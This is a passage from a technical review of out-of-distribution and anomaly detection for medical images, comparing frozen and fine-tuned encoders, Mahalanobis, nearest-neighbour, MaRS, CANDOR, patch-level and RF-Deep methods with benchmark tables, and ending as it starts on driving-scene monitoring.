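| Highest class probability | 55.90%, 80.91% | 50.16%, 32.51% | 53.50%, 78.45% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.63%, 90.18% | 55.44%, 37.75% | 97.66%, 100.00% |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 63.21%, 90.91% | 76.48%, 51.47% | 96.15%, 100.00% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.84%, 100.00% | 97.11%, 98.50% | 99.46%, 100.00% |

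The distance scores beat the highest class probability in every column. On ImageNet, scores based on class outputs tend to do better than those based on features. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may give their features a more compact shape, but they didn't test this.

In the surgery benchmark, three of the four scores did worse on far shifts than on near ones. An image can be very different from the ID data and still be close to one of the classes. For example, the classifier gave its class for frames without an instrument higher scores on bowel polyps than on ID images. When it predicted "grasper", its average probability was 94.04% on robotic instruments from operations on pigs and 79.07% on ID images.

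Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the apparent success of the Mahalanobis distance over all layers may be misleading. The method weights the layers using validation images that include OOD examples, which a hospital may not have. It also uses early layers, which respond to colours and edges and therefore to the scanner and stain. In one near set for the cancer slides, the cell type differed but the scanner and institution were the same as for the ID images, and detection became much worse. In another, the species, scanner and institution also differed, and the score separated the images almost perfectly.

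The same doubt applies to the brain results. Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 97.66% on the near shifts and 98.78% when only the scanner or MRI sequence changed. The stroke and glioma scans came from other public collections, so the score may have reflected how those hospitals acquired the scans rather than the disease.

### Frozen features on the same cancer slides

In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) repeated the cancer-slide benchmark with a frozen encoder, a small vision transformer pretrained with labels and not specialized in medicine. They used the same data splits, so their results can be roughly compared with the fine-tuned classifier's.

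| Score | Features | Other scanners | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Fine-tuned | 57.97% | 61.63% | 90.18% |
| Nearest neighbours | Frozen | 90.92% | 80.10% | 99.95% |
| Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned | 58.60% | 63.21% | 90.91% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Frozen | 92.56% | 83.80% | 99.99% |
| Highest class probability | Fine-tuned | 53.37% | 55.90% | 80.91% |
| Highest class probability | Frozen, linear classifier | 46.71% | 48.93% | 62.73% |

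With frozen features, both distance scores gained roughly 20 points on near shifts and more than 30 on scanner changes. The two teams may have used different network designs, so freezing the weights may not explain the whole gain. However, Gutbrod and colleagues tuned their methods on near-shift validation images, which should have favoured the fine-tuned classifier. The gain also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that training on one kind of image removes features describing how the image was acquired.

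The highest class probability became a worse detection score with frozen features. On near shifts, the same features gave an AUROC of about 49% or 80%, depending on the score.

Frozen features detected a change of scanner alone more easily than the near shifts, most of which combined a new cancer type with a new scanner or stain. We can't tell from the average over the near sets how well the detector did on the one set that kept the scanner and institution the same.

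Skin photographs offer a cleaner test of unseen disease because the ID and OOD images came from the same collection. Di Salvo and colleagues used non-melanocytic lesions as ID and melanocytic lesions, which arise from pigment cells, as OOD. Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 57.24%, and none of the nine scores they tried exceeded 59.24%. The task is unusually hard because the ID group mixes several diagnoses and has only 1,535 training images. Still, these results are a reason not to read the 80% on cancer slides as the detection rate for a new disease.

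### Scoring what an autoencoder fails to reproduce

Instead of measuring distance from ID features, a developer can train a model to reconstruct ID images and flag any new image that the model reconstructs badly. Diffusion models can do this, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) points out that they need many steps per image, which makes real-time use in a clinic less practical.

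Comparing pixels also works poorly on tissue. According to *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images*, pixel errors are often too sensitive to edges and background and miss larger differences in content. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* therefore combined an autoencoder with a foundation model that extracts features from tissue patches. The combination detected near and far shifts better than existing slide classifiers, and using a foundation model to extract the features was important to the result.

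Reconstructing features does not always detect shifts better than measuring distances between them. In the cancer-slide test by Di Salvo and colleagues, a plain autoencoder on frozen features reached a near-shift AUROC of 77.80%, compared with 80.10% for nearest neighbours. They argue that the autoencoder is good enough, but that detectors add up its errors badly. Their method, MaRS, changes only how the errors are added up.

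First, the developer trains a small autoencoder on the ID features. It compresses each vector z to 128 numbers and expands them again into an approximation ẑ, and training minimizes ‖z − ẑ‖². The difference is the residual:

r = z − ẑ

The developer then computes the covariance matrix Σ_r of the ID residuals. For a new image, the detector computes the residual and scores it by a Mahalanobis distance:

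MaRS score = rᵀ Σ_r⁻¹ r

Suppose each residual has only two components, which are uncorrelated and have ID variances of 1 and 0.01. One new image has the residual (1, 0) and another has (0, 0.4). Ordinary reconstruction uses the squared length of the residual, which is 1 for the first image and 0.16 for the second, so the first looks more anomalous. MaRS divides each squared component by its variance before adding them, which gives 1 for the first image and 0.16/0.01 = 16 for the second.

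Real residuals are similarly uneven. On the cancer slides, fewer than a third of the directions held over 90% of the residual variance. Di Salvo and colleagues also compared residuals of breast-cell images with those of ID images and found that the OOD-to-ID ratio was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the others. MaRS also needs no class labels. Subtracting the reconstruction removes much of the variation between classes, so a single covariance matrix is enough.

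The weighting raised the plain autoencoder's AUROC from 77.80% to 83.43% on the near-shift slides and from 50.90% to 59.24% on the skin lesions. MaRS had a much smaller advantage over Mahalanobis++, averaging 86.01% across five tests compared with 85.34%, and Mahalanobis++ was slightly ahead on the near-shift slides. A simpler PCA-based residual averaged 85.03%.

Di Salvo and colleagues report that MaRS was significantly better than Mahalanobis++, but the test is weak. They ran MaRS three times on each of five test sets and paired each run with the same Mahalanobis++ result, which does not vary between runs. The 15 pairs are not independent, and MaRS had the higher average AUROC on only three of the five test sets. Its practical advantage is that it matches a strong method without labels.

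Di Salvo and colleagues also tried the small and base versions of DINOv3 on chest X-rays and skin lesions. Mahalanobis++ generally did worse with base-size encoders than with small ones, whereas Barkley and colleagues found that larger DINOv3 encoders improved detection on photographs. Mahalanobis++ probably did worse because the covariance estimate is noisier with more dimensions. With 1,535 skin images and Gaussian features, the distances of new ID images would be too large by a factor of about 1.3 at 384 dimensions and 2.0 at 768. However, MaRS inverts a matrix of the same size and remained stable. Di Salvo and colleagues think this is because taking residuals filters out some of the unhelpful variation.

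### Checking whether an encoder separates a disease

When a detector misses a disease, the encoder may not have preserved the difference, or the score may not have captured it. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) introduces a way to examine the encoder itself. CANDOR is not an OOD detector, because it requires labels indicating which images show the disease.

It starts with a group of images acquired in the same way, such as chest X-rays from one site and one view. From this group it draws equally many images with a finding (positives) and without it (negatives). For each positive image x, it finds the five most similar positives and the five most similar negatives and averages the cosine similarities:

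c⁺(x) = average similarity to the five nearest positives

c⁻(x) = average similarity to the five nearest negatives

The image is discordant if c⁻ is greater than c⁺, meaning its closest healthy neighbours resemble it more than its closest diseased ones do. The discordance rate D is the share of positives that are discordant, so lower is better. For one X-ray of a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, c⁻ was 0.495 and c⁺ was 0.290, so the encoder had placed it among X-rays without a pneumothorax.

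Using equal numbers of positives and negatives fixes the chance level of D at 0.5, because swapping the labels of the two sets changes nothing if the features contain no information about the finding. With all available images, the negatives would usually outnumber the positives, and the larger set would contain closer neighbours by chance. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues shuffled the labels of their chest X-rays, the median rate was 0.498 with equal sets and 0.996 with all images. A developer who didn't equalise the sets would conclude that every encoder fails on rare findings.

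On 12 chest findings, RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays without labels, had the lowest D at 0.277. Four sizes of DINOv3 scored between 0.405 and 0.428, and a transformer with random weights scored 0.463. Making DINOv3 40 times larger did not help, and the smallest version had the lowest D of the four. On a smaller sample, raising the image resolution from 224 to 512 pixels lowered the large DINOv3's D only from 0.438 to 0.414.

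These figures cannot be converted into OOD detection rates. A detector for an unseen disease has no positive examples, so it can only measure how far a new image lies from the negatives. A diseased image may lie closest to other diseased images but still be close enough to healthy ones to pass as normal. If images of a rare disease lay far from everything, including one another, they could be discordant and still easy to detect. A rate near 0.5 is a reason to test an encoder on that disease before relying on distances, but it does not prove that the encoder will fail.

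D also differs from classification performance. On glaucoma, the median D over ten encoders was 0.500, yet linear classifiers on the trained encoders reached AUROCs between 0.639 and 0.717. A linear classifier can pick out a faint direction that indicates the disease, while cosine similarity combines that direction with every other difference between two eyes. An unsupervised detector has the same difficulty as cosine similarity because it has no labels to identify the relevant direction.

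When the inputs are ordinary, a distance is also worse than the classifier's own confidence at predicting the classifier's errors. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried to predict which chest X-rays a classifier would get wrong. Across many combinations of encoder, finding and test site, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.677 for nearest neighbours and 0.659 for the Mahalanobis distance.

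### General encoders and medical ones

CANDOR allows a comparison of general and medical encoders on several kinds of image. The table gives D for the best medical encoder, the four DINOv3 models and the transformer with random weights.

| Task | Best medical encoder | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest findings | 0.277 (RAD-DINO) | 0.405–0.428 | 0.463 |
| Tumour in tissue patches | 0.027 (UNI2, Prov-GigaPath) | 0.066–0.090 | 0.117 |
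| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.099 (FLAIR) | 0.161–0.198 | 0.244 |
| Malignant skin lesions | 0.187 (DermLIP) | 0.195–0.225 | 0.373 |
| Glaucoma | 0.431 (FLAIR) | 0.498–0.548 | 0.461 |
| Bird species within a family | – | 0.045–0.059 | 0.436 |

The best medical encoder beat all four DINOv3 models on every medical task, though only narrowly on skin. The choice of medical encoder still matters, since RETFound, an encoder for fundus photographs, did worse on diabetic retinopathy (D = 0.187) than the largest DINOv3 (D = 0.161). DINOv3 separated similar bird species far better than it separated most diseases, which supports the suspicion that results on ordinary photographs overstate what general encoders can do in a clinic.

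The random transformer's 0.117 on tumour patches means that simple colour and texture are enough to separate many of them, so a low rate on that task is weak evidence that an encoder has learned anything subtle about cancer.

The training method may matter as much as the images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained two sizes of DINOv3 on the same chest X-rays in three ways. The average D was 0.446 with image-text pairs, 0.378 with unlabelled images and 0.329 with labels. They caution that six encoders are too few for a firm conclusion, but one would expect this order if radiology reports leave out details that a detector needs.

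Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, tested OOD detection itself. They held out some tissue types while training a classifier and used them as OOD, so that ID and OOD images came from the same collection. They fine-tuned every encoder, which means that the results compare starting weights and not frozen features. These are the results for colon tissue with the same transformer design:

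| Starting weights | Classification accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 97.21% | 84.20% | 86.21% |
| CLIP | 93.91% | 78.77% | 81.95% |
| BioMedCLIP | 96.49% | 74.23% | 86.48% |
| QuiltNet | 95.02% | 81.73% | 83.18% |
| Labelled cancer patches | 96.79% | 92.08% | 90.79% |

BioMedCLIP classified tissue more accurately than QuiltNet, but its Mahalanobis AUROC was 7.5 points lower. A hospital that chose its encoder by accuracy would have picked the one trained on ImageNet, which did worse on both detection scores than the one trained on labelled cancer patches. The cancer-trained encoder worked best, with only about 272,000 training patches covering 32 classes of cancer. QuiltNet was trained on a million pairs of pathology images and text but had no advantage over the ImageNet encoder.

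The held-out tissue types include easy ones, such as fat and empty background, so an AUROC of 92% doesn't mean the detector would find a rare tumour. On breast tumours, where the held-out classes were tumour subtypes and benign lesions, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 80.50% with the cancer-patch weights and 77.43% with ImageNet weights. With QuiltNet it had 64.17%, but the QuiltNet classifier was only 60.16% accurate, so the fine-tuning may have gone wrong.

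A hospital with enough images could also train its own encoder. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025) trained small encoders with eight self-supervised methods on 11 medical data sets and scored OOD images by the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. They counted images from another data set or subset as OOD, so a pair such as chest X-rays and colon slides is a far shift. Starting from ImageNet weights consistently improved classification, and it made no significant difference whether the ImageNet training had used labels. Given BioMedCLIP's results, neither finding necessarily holds for OOD detection.

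### Whole slides and traces of the hospital

Most of the tests above use small crops, but pathologists examine slides that contain billions of pixels. A single slide may show a tumour, healthy tissue and fat. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the whole slide, using two frozen pathology models. TITAN turns each slide into one vector, and CONCH turns each patch into a separate vector.

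The image-only version of their detector needs only one example slide per ID class. With TITAN, the example's vector is the prototype for its class, and the score is the new slide's highest cosine similarity to any prototype. With CONCH, the prototype is the average of the example's patch vectors. For each class, the detector averages the similarities of the new slide's ten best-matching patches, and the score is the highest of these averages. Using only ten patches keeps irrelevant tissue from diluting a small tumour's effect on the score, but the detector could miss a tumour of an unseen type if ten other patches on the slide closely match one prototype.

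Kahya and colleagues' full method, ZIO, combines each image prototype with a text prototype in equal parts. They report that it beat the image-only version, the text-only version and 40 other detectors on more than 14,700 slides from five sources. For those 40, they trained a ResNet-18, a network designed for images, on the frozen slide vectors. Neighbouring numbers in such a vector have no spatial relation, so this setup may understate how well simpler methods could perform on the same features.

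Kahya and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Pocevičiūtė, which found that existing pathology detectors don't generalize well to slides from external cohorts. One likely reason is that pathology features partly encode which hospital a slide came from. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* describes tests in which Kömen, de Jong and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the medical centre from frozen features. The classifiers identified the centre for most tissue patches with every foundation model tested. The features of Virchow2, a pathology encoder, were divided mainly between normal tissue and tumour, and secondarily by medical centre.

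These traces help a detector that should flag slides from a new site, but they interfere when the hospital wants to accept such slides and flag only new diseases. Fitting the detector on slides from several hospitals should reduce this problem if it uses the Mahalanobis distance, because the directions that separate hospitals would then have a large variance and the distance would give them less weight.

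### Wrong scan, new scanner or unseen disease

The table groups the main results by what changed, and all of them use Mahalanobis distances. The frozen results come from Di Salvo and colleagues, who used a general-purpose encoder, except those on other chest findings, which Islam and colleagues obtained with the medical model UniMedCLIP. The fine-tuned results come from Gutbrod and colleagues. For unseen disease, the AUROC tends to be lower when the images differ less in other ways.

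| What changed | Test images | Frozen features | Fine-tuned classifier | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong modality or organ | Cervical or breast cells instead of the expected cancer slides | 99.99% | 90.91% | Stain and preparation |
| Wrong modality or organ | Heart or abdominal MRI instead of brain MRI | – | 100.00% | Source collection |
| Scanner or site | Cancer slides from other scanners | 92.56% | 58.60% | Little |
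| Scanner or site | Children's chest X-rays instead of adults' | 93.09% | – | Age and anatomy |
| Unseen disease | Other cancer types | 83.80% | 63.21% | Scanner or stain in most sets |
| Unseen disease | Stroke or glioma, pooled with brain CT | – | 96.15% | Source collection; modality for CT |
| Unseen disease | Other findings on chest X-rays | 62.00% | – | Possibly the source collection |
| Unseen disease | Melanocytic skin lesions | 57.24% | – | Nothing obvious |

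## Detecting small abnormalities in medical images

Unseen diseases were the hardest shift to detect in the whole-image tests, probably in part because the abnormalities can be small. A nodule can cover less than 1% of a chest X-ray, but the detector represents the whole X-ray as a single vector.

### How averaging dilutes a lesion

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and computes a vector for each one. The simplest way to describe the whole image is to average these vectors. If a lesion changes 4 of 256 patch vectors by 1 unit in the same feature direction, the average changes by 4/256, or about 0.016, in that direction.

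A detector's ability to detect this shift depends on how much normal images vary in the same direction. If patches of healthy tissue have a standard deviation of 0.25, each changed patch lies 4 standard deviations from normal. If the patches varied independently, the average of 256 would have a standard deviation of 0.25/16 ≈ 0.016, and the lesion would shift it by one standard deviation. But patches vary together, since a brighter exposure or a larger patient changes many of them at once. If this raises the standard deviation of the average to 0.1, the lesion shifts it by only 0.16 standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance can't restore the lost sensitivity, because it divides the shift by this same standard deviation.

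Many transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches in each layer. Roughly, each layer adds a weighted average to it:

update = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₅₆v₂₅₆

Here vᵢ is a transformed version of patch i's vector, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The network learns during training how to compute the weights from the image. If the four lesion patches get 20% of the total weight, a one-unit change in each shifts the update by 0.2, about 13 times as much as the plain average. If they get 0.1%, the shift is 0.001. A class token can therefore keep more or less of a lesion than the average does, depending on its training objective. Patches also exchange information between layers, so a lesion can alter the vectors of patches it doesn't touch.

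### Small changes in chest X-rays

In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of small-lesion signal on three collections totalling 492,724 chest X-rays. They altered a small spot in half of the images and trained a linear classifier on frozen features to tell altered images from unaltered ones. This task is easier than OOD detection because the classifier learns from labelled examples of the change.

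The experiments covered five encoders: RAD-DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3, BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP. The last two learned from medical images paired with text. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 87 million each for RAD-DINO and DINOv2. The alterations to the 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images ranged from dots with a radius of one pixel to faint patterns 64 pixels wide that imitate lung disease.

For each image, Muthyala and colleagues compared the class token (or MedSigLIP's equivalent), the average of all patches, and the average of only the patches that touch the alteration. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five encoders on one of the collections.

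| Alteration | Width | Class token | All patches | Patches at the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred spot | 4 pixels | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.994–1.000 |
| Fine mesh, as in lung fibrosis | 32 pixels | 0.500–0.527 | 0.500–0.533 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Blur from vertical motion | 64 pixels | 0.527–0.726 | 0.528–0.726 | 1.000 |

The class token had no clear advantage over the plain average. DINOv3 did best on the 64-pixel blur, so a larger encoder may help when the alteration is big enough. RAD-DINO scored 0.537 on that blur, below DINOv2's 0.611, although the two have the same design and RAD-DINO was trained on X-rays.

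A ResNet-50 baseline fine-tuned on small windows around the blurred spot scored 0.983 when the spot was 8 pixels wide, so the pixels contain the information needed to detect it. The problem isn't specific to transformers, because a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, which is a convolutional network, scored 0.500 on whole images.

The near-perfect scores in the last column are hard to accept for the smallest spots. BioMedCLIP takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a 4-pixel spot shrinks to less than one pixel. Its local AUROC was still 0.998, compared with 0.685 for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 applied directly to the spot. Muthyala and colleagues define the local average only for altered images. If they averaged different patches in the unaltered ones, the classifier may have learned to distinguish two kinds of average instead of detecting blur.

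Their control experiment seems more reliable. They made the alterations at each encoder's own input resolution, and a 4-pixel change was undetectable with either kind of pooling. For changes of 16 and 32 pixels, AUROC was 0.692–0.994 with local patch pooling and 0.505–0.895 with the class token. Local pooling still helped, but the class token sometimes retained much of the information about the change.

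An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this weakness. The same class tokens identified enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions with AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.913, and adding a small alteration to the test images hardly changed these scores.

### Results by lesion size

Muthyala and colleagues then studied real lesions in ChestX-Det10, a set of 3,543 chest X-rays in which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. They used 1,462 boxes showing calcifications, nodules and masses.

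In the image test, a classifier used the class token to decide whether an X-ray contained a given type of lesion. The test compared the classifier's AUROC on the half of the positive X-rays with smaller lesions and the half with larger ones. In the box test, the classifier had to distinguish lesion boxes from random regions of similar size in X-rays without that type of lesion. Each cell gives the range over the five encoders.

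| Lesion | Median box | Image test, smaller half | Image test, larger half | Box test, class token | Box test, patches in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 28 × 28 pixels | 0.574–0.689 | 0.686–0.831 | 0.658–0.811 | 0.900–0.975 |
| Nodule | 45 × 45 pixels | 0.605–0.661 | 0.689–0.854 | 0.688–0.836 | 0.899–0.964 |
| Mass | 147 × 147 pixels | 0.627–0.783 | 0.665–0.936 | 0.562–0.862 | 0.948–0.991 |

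In the image test, smaller lesions were harder to detect in 14 of the 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type, with scores 0.118 lower on average. The largest difference was for RAD-DINO on nodules, which scored 0.611 on smaller nodules and 0.854 on larger ones. The results for masses are uncertain because the test set contains only 31 of them. When the test used the patches inside the box, larger lesions were no longer consistently easier to detect.

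Dilution doesn't fully explain the gain from local pooling. If it did, calcifications should gain the most because they are the smallest. But averaged over the encoders, local pooling raised AUROC by 0.182 for calcifications and by 0.241 for masses, which typically cover about 2% of the image. Some of the gain may come from the comparison regions. A random region can fall outside the lungs, so a classifier that recognizes lung tissue would already do well on the local features.

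A radiologist also supplied every box. Muthyala and colleagues acknowledge that a working system would have to find the region on its own and describe the local results as an upper bound.

### Image pairs that one encoder merges

An encoder can also lose differences that are large and obvious. In *MediConfusion*, Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024) searched about 80,000 radiology images for pairs with nearly identical features in BioMedCLIP (cosine similarity of at least 0.9) but not in DINOv2 (at most 0.75). The two images in such a pair look clearly different to a radiologist.

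They suspect that training on captions is responsible. If a training batch contains a brain scan, a knee X-ray and a heart ultrasound, coarse features are enough to match each image with its caption, so training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping finer ones. A detector that measures distance in BioMedCLIP's features could then miss an unfamiliar image because its features are nearly identical to those of a familiar one.

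Sepehri and colleagues used the pairs to test chatbots that accept images. They wrote 352 questions in which the two images of a pair share a question but have different correct answers, and a radiologist checked them. Random guessing gets both answers right for 25% of pairs. Of the 13 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, with 29.55%. GPT-4o got 18.75%, and LLaVA-Med, a medical model, got 1.14%. In most of the failures, the model gave the same answer to both images.

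These scores don't measure how often BioMedCLIP merges different images, because Sepehri and colleagues chose pairs that it merges. They didn't also search for pairs that DINOv2 merges and BioMedCLIP separates, and a similarity of 0.75 may not mean the same thing in both feature spaces. Still, the pairs are a good reason to check a medical vision-language encoder against a purely visual one before relying on the medical encoder's distances.

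### Comparing each patch with normal tissue

A detector can avoid pooling by scoring every patch separately. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) stores the DINOv2 patch vectors of normal images and measures how far each patch of a new image is from its nearest stored neighbour. It combines these distances into an image score. Researchers working on driving images use similar comparisons to locate unknown objects on the road.

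Medical collections with thousands of normal scans make this memory very large. Schulthess and Konukoglu (2025), in *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, replace the stored patches with a small set of cluster centres. A Dirichlet process mixture is a Gaussian mixture that adjusts its number of clusters to the data. The developer allows up to K clusters, here 500, and divides a total weight of 1 among them like pieces broken off a stick:

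π₁ = v₁ and π_k = v_k (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − v_{k−1})

Each v_k is the share of the remaining stick that cluster k takes. If v₁ is 0.5 and v₂ is 0.4, the first two clusters get weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and 0.3 is left for the other clusters.

Schulthess and Konukoglu resize each normal image to 448 × 448 pixels, which gives 1,024 patches, and scale every patch vector to length 1. The fitting algorithm is a form of expectation-maximization that processes 12 images at a time and keeps running averages for each cluster. Clusters that attract few patches shrink until their weight is almost zero, and the detector drops them. Between 120 and 150 clusters remained. With the means μ_k of these clusters, the anomaly score of a patch vector y is

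1 − maximum over k of cos(y, μ_k)

The detector interpolates the patch scores into a map of the whole image. The scores use cosine similarity, which ignores the fitted variances, because it mostly worked better than the clusters' likelihoods. On brain MRI, cosine similarity also matched each brain structure to the same cluster more consistently, even in patients with lesions.

The method was tested on brain MRI with tumours, liver CT with tumours and OCT scans of diseased retinas. Each dataset contains 2,468 to 8,179 normal images and 733 to 3,119 abnormal ones. The table gives AUROC and average precision for individual pixels, so they are not comparable with the whole-image results. PatchCore is an older nearest-patch method, used here with features from ResNet-18, a small convolutional network.

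| Images | Dirichlet mixture | *AnomalyDINO*, full memory | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 96.21%, 43.43% | 97.71%, 58.69% | 98.34%, 67.37% |
| Liver CT | 95.46%, 9.02% | 97.24%, 17.91% | 96.67%, 5.66% |
| Retinal OCT | 90.20%, 41.66% | 94.04%, 50.45% | 97.08%, 70.47% |

The mixture is somewhat less accurate than the full memory bank, but it is faster and uses less memory. On brain MRI, it took 39 milliseconds per image and 1.6 GB, compared with 422 milliseconds and 33.1 GB for the full memory bank. PatchCore had the best results on brain and retina, two of the three sets, so this approach doesn't require DINOv2 features.

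Patch scores are also prone to false alarms. Schulthess and Konukoglu set the threshold to flag 1% of the pixels in healthy images, which is about 2,000 pixels per image, or the area of ten patches. At that threshold, the Dice score (twice the overlap between flagged and true lesion areas, divided by the sum of the two areas) was 45.87% on brain MRI and 14.76% on liver CT.

An alarm for the whole image needs a much stricter threshold than one for a single patch. If a detector raises the alarm when any of 1,024 patches exceeds the threshold, and each healthy patch independently has a 1% chance of exceeding it, practically every healthy image will trigger the alarm. Keeping false alarms to 5% of images would require a rate of about 0.005% per patch. Neighbouring patches vary together, so the threshold can be less strict than this calculation implies. Even so, a rare but harmless object, such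 as a surgical clip, can still trigger the alarm. Averaging the patch scores would reduce such false alarms, but it would again dilute the signal from a small abnormality.

Schulthess and Konukoglu tested only local lesions, not far shifts such as scans of the wrong organ. Those scans would probably contain many unfamiliar patches.

### Training a classifier around the predicted tumour

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's method, RF-Deep, uses the lung-tumour network's output to select which parts of a scan to analyse. The network's encoder is a Swin transformer pretrained on 10,432 CT scans and fine-tuned on 317 lung-cancer scans, so its features are more specialized than DINOv2's.

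For each predicted tumour, RF-Deep cuts out cubes 128 mm wide, placed at random so that the tumour lies somewhere inside. It averages the encoder's features over each cube at five stages of the network, which gives 1,488 numbers. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees, then estimates the probability that the cube comes from an OOD scan. The scan's score is the average of this probability over four cubes.

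The forest learns from labelled ID and OOD scans. With 20 of each, the average AUROC was above 90%. When the type of shift is unknown, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan recommend training one forest for each failure the hospital expects and averaging the forests' outputs.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. It covers 2,232 CT scans, including 140 ID scans for testing. The table gives AUROCs for RF-Deep and for a Mahalanobis distance on the same encoder's features. For the last column, the forests trained only on other kinds of OOD scan.

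| OOD scans | Number | Mahalanobis | RF-Deep, trained on this shift | RF-Deep, not trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism (near) | 1,225 | 87.30% | 95.80% | 91.20% |
| Chest scans without COVID-19 (near) | 120 | 84.50% | 93.30% | 91.00% |
| COVID-19 (near) | 110 | 71.15% | – | 94.71% |
| Breast cancer (near) | 66 | 96.40% | – | 97.32% |
| Kidney cancer (far) | 489 | 99.20% | 100.00% | 99.80% |
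| Healthy pancreas (far) | 82 | 99.20% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The Mahalanobis distance already detects far shifts, so RF-Deep is mainly useful for near ones. RF-Deep kept an advantage on diseases missing from its training data, but it missed more embolism scans when it had not been trained on embolisms. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution scans, it accepted 25.7% of embolism scans without that training, compared with 15.2% with it.

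Most of this improvement seems to come from the labelled OOD examples. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan placed the cubes without regard to the predicted tumour, AUROC on embolism scans was still 93.70%. Centring the analysis on the tumour added only about 2 of the 8.5 points gained by moving from the Mahalanobis distance to RF-Deep.

The averaged forests remain weak on small predicted tumours. When the predicted volume was at most 4.32 cm³, about the size of a ball 2 cm across, they missed 69% of embolism scans and 54% of chest scans without COVID-19, but no kidney or pancreas scans. A tumour of that size fills about 0.2% of the cube, so dilution may be part of the problem here too. Forests trained on the specific shift missed only 6% of the embolism scans and 17% of the chest scans, but a hospital would have to know which shift to expect.

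RF-Deep also needs a predicted tumour to place its cubes. The network predicted no tumour in 10.1% of embolism scans and about a third of the scans in each of the other three sets used for training. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest flagging every such scan as OOD, which would wrongly flag about 2.8% of the ID scans. But all their ID patients had confirmed tumours, so this rule would raise many more false alarms in a hospital that runs the program on people who may be healthy.

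The forest can also learn how the ID scans were made instead of what they show. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested this by removing groups of ID scans from the training data and checking whether the forests wrongly flagged them. Removing one scanner manufacturer caused few errors. But when they removed one group of reconstruction kernels, the filters that determine how sharp a CT image looks, the averaged forests flagged 42.68% of those scans, compared with under 2% for each of the other two kernel groups. The researchers attribute the high rate to other acquisition differences that accompany the kernel. Either way, a hospital that changes its scanning protocol would need to add new ID examples and retrain the forest.

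## Monitoring whole driving scenes

Keser and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.95 on real road obstacles using a detector that represents each scene as one vector. This is surprising because a piece of lost cargo can take up as small a share of a road image as a nodule does of a chest X-ray, so it should be about as hard to detect this way. Their benchmark of pretrained encoders for driving appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and at the British Machine Vision Conference that November.

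They score whole frames partly because pixel-level detectors raise many false alarms, as patch scores do on medical scans. They also argue that a frame with one anomaly probably contains others that a pixel-level detector missed, so a safety mechanism should process the whole frame again.

### Reference streets, test shifts and encoders

The ID data are street scenes in clear weather. For most tests, Keser and colleagues fit the detector to the training images of Cityscapes, which come from German cities, and use its validation images as ID test images. For tests on real bad weather, they use ACDC, which pairs each photograph taken in fog, at night, in rain or in snow with a clear photograph of the same place. In these tests, ACDC's clear training photographs are the reference and its clear validation photographs are the ID test images.

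| What differs from the ID data | Test images | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Lost and Found: real obstacles, such as cargo and traffic cones, on German streets | Cityscapes |
| Objects | Bravo-Synobj: objects that a generative model painted into Cityscapes images | Cityscapes |
| Appearance | Cityscapes images with synthetic fog, lens flare or raindrops on the lens | Cityscapes |
| Appearance | Real fog, night, rain and snow | ACDC |
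| Both | Obstacle images from *SegmentMeIfYouCan*; street scenes from India | Cityscapes |

The 19 encoders are eight versions of CLIP, five of DINO, four of DINOv2 and two of Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO is an object detector that finds objects named in a text prompt. It was trained on photographs with boxes around the objects, and its image encoder is a Swin transformer, either base (SwinB) or tiny (SwinT). Keser and colleagues use only the image encoders and score their features with cosine similarity (to every reference image or to the mean), a one-class support vector machine, a Gaussian mixture or a normalizing flow. They didn't try nearest neighbours on the pretrained features.

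The comparison covers 95 combinations of encoder and score. The best one can be identified only from the OOD test results, so the top figure on any single test is somewhat optimistic. A combination that does well on many tests is more convincing.

The main tables of the two versions agree, except that the conference paper puts the combined shifts in its supplement. Only the preprint mentions the few OOD images that help set the alarm threshold. These images don't affect the reported FPR95, but they make the working detector less unsupervised than both versions claim.

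### Real obstacles and painted ones

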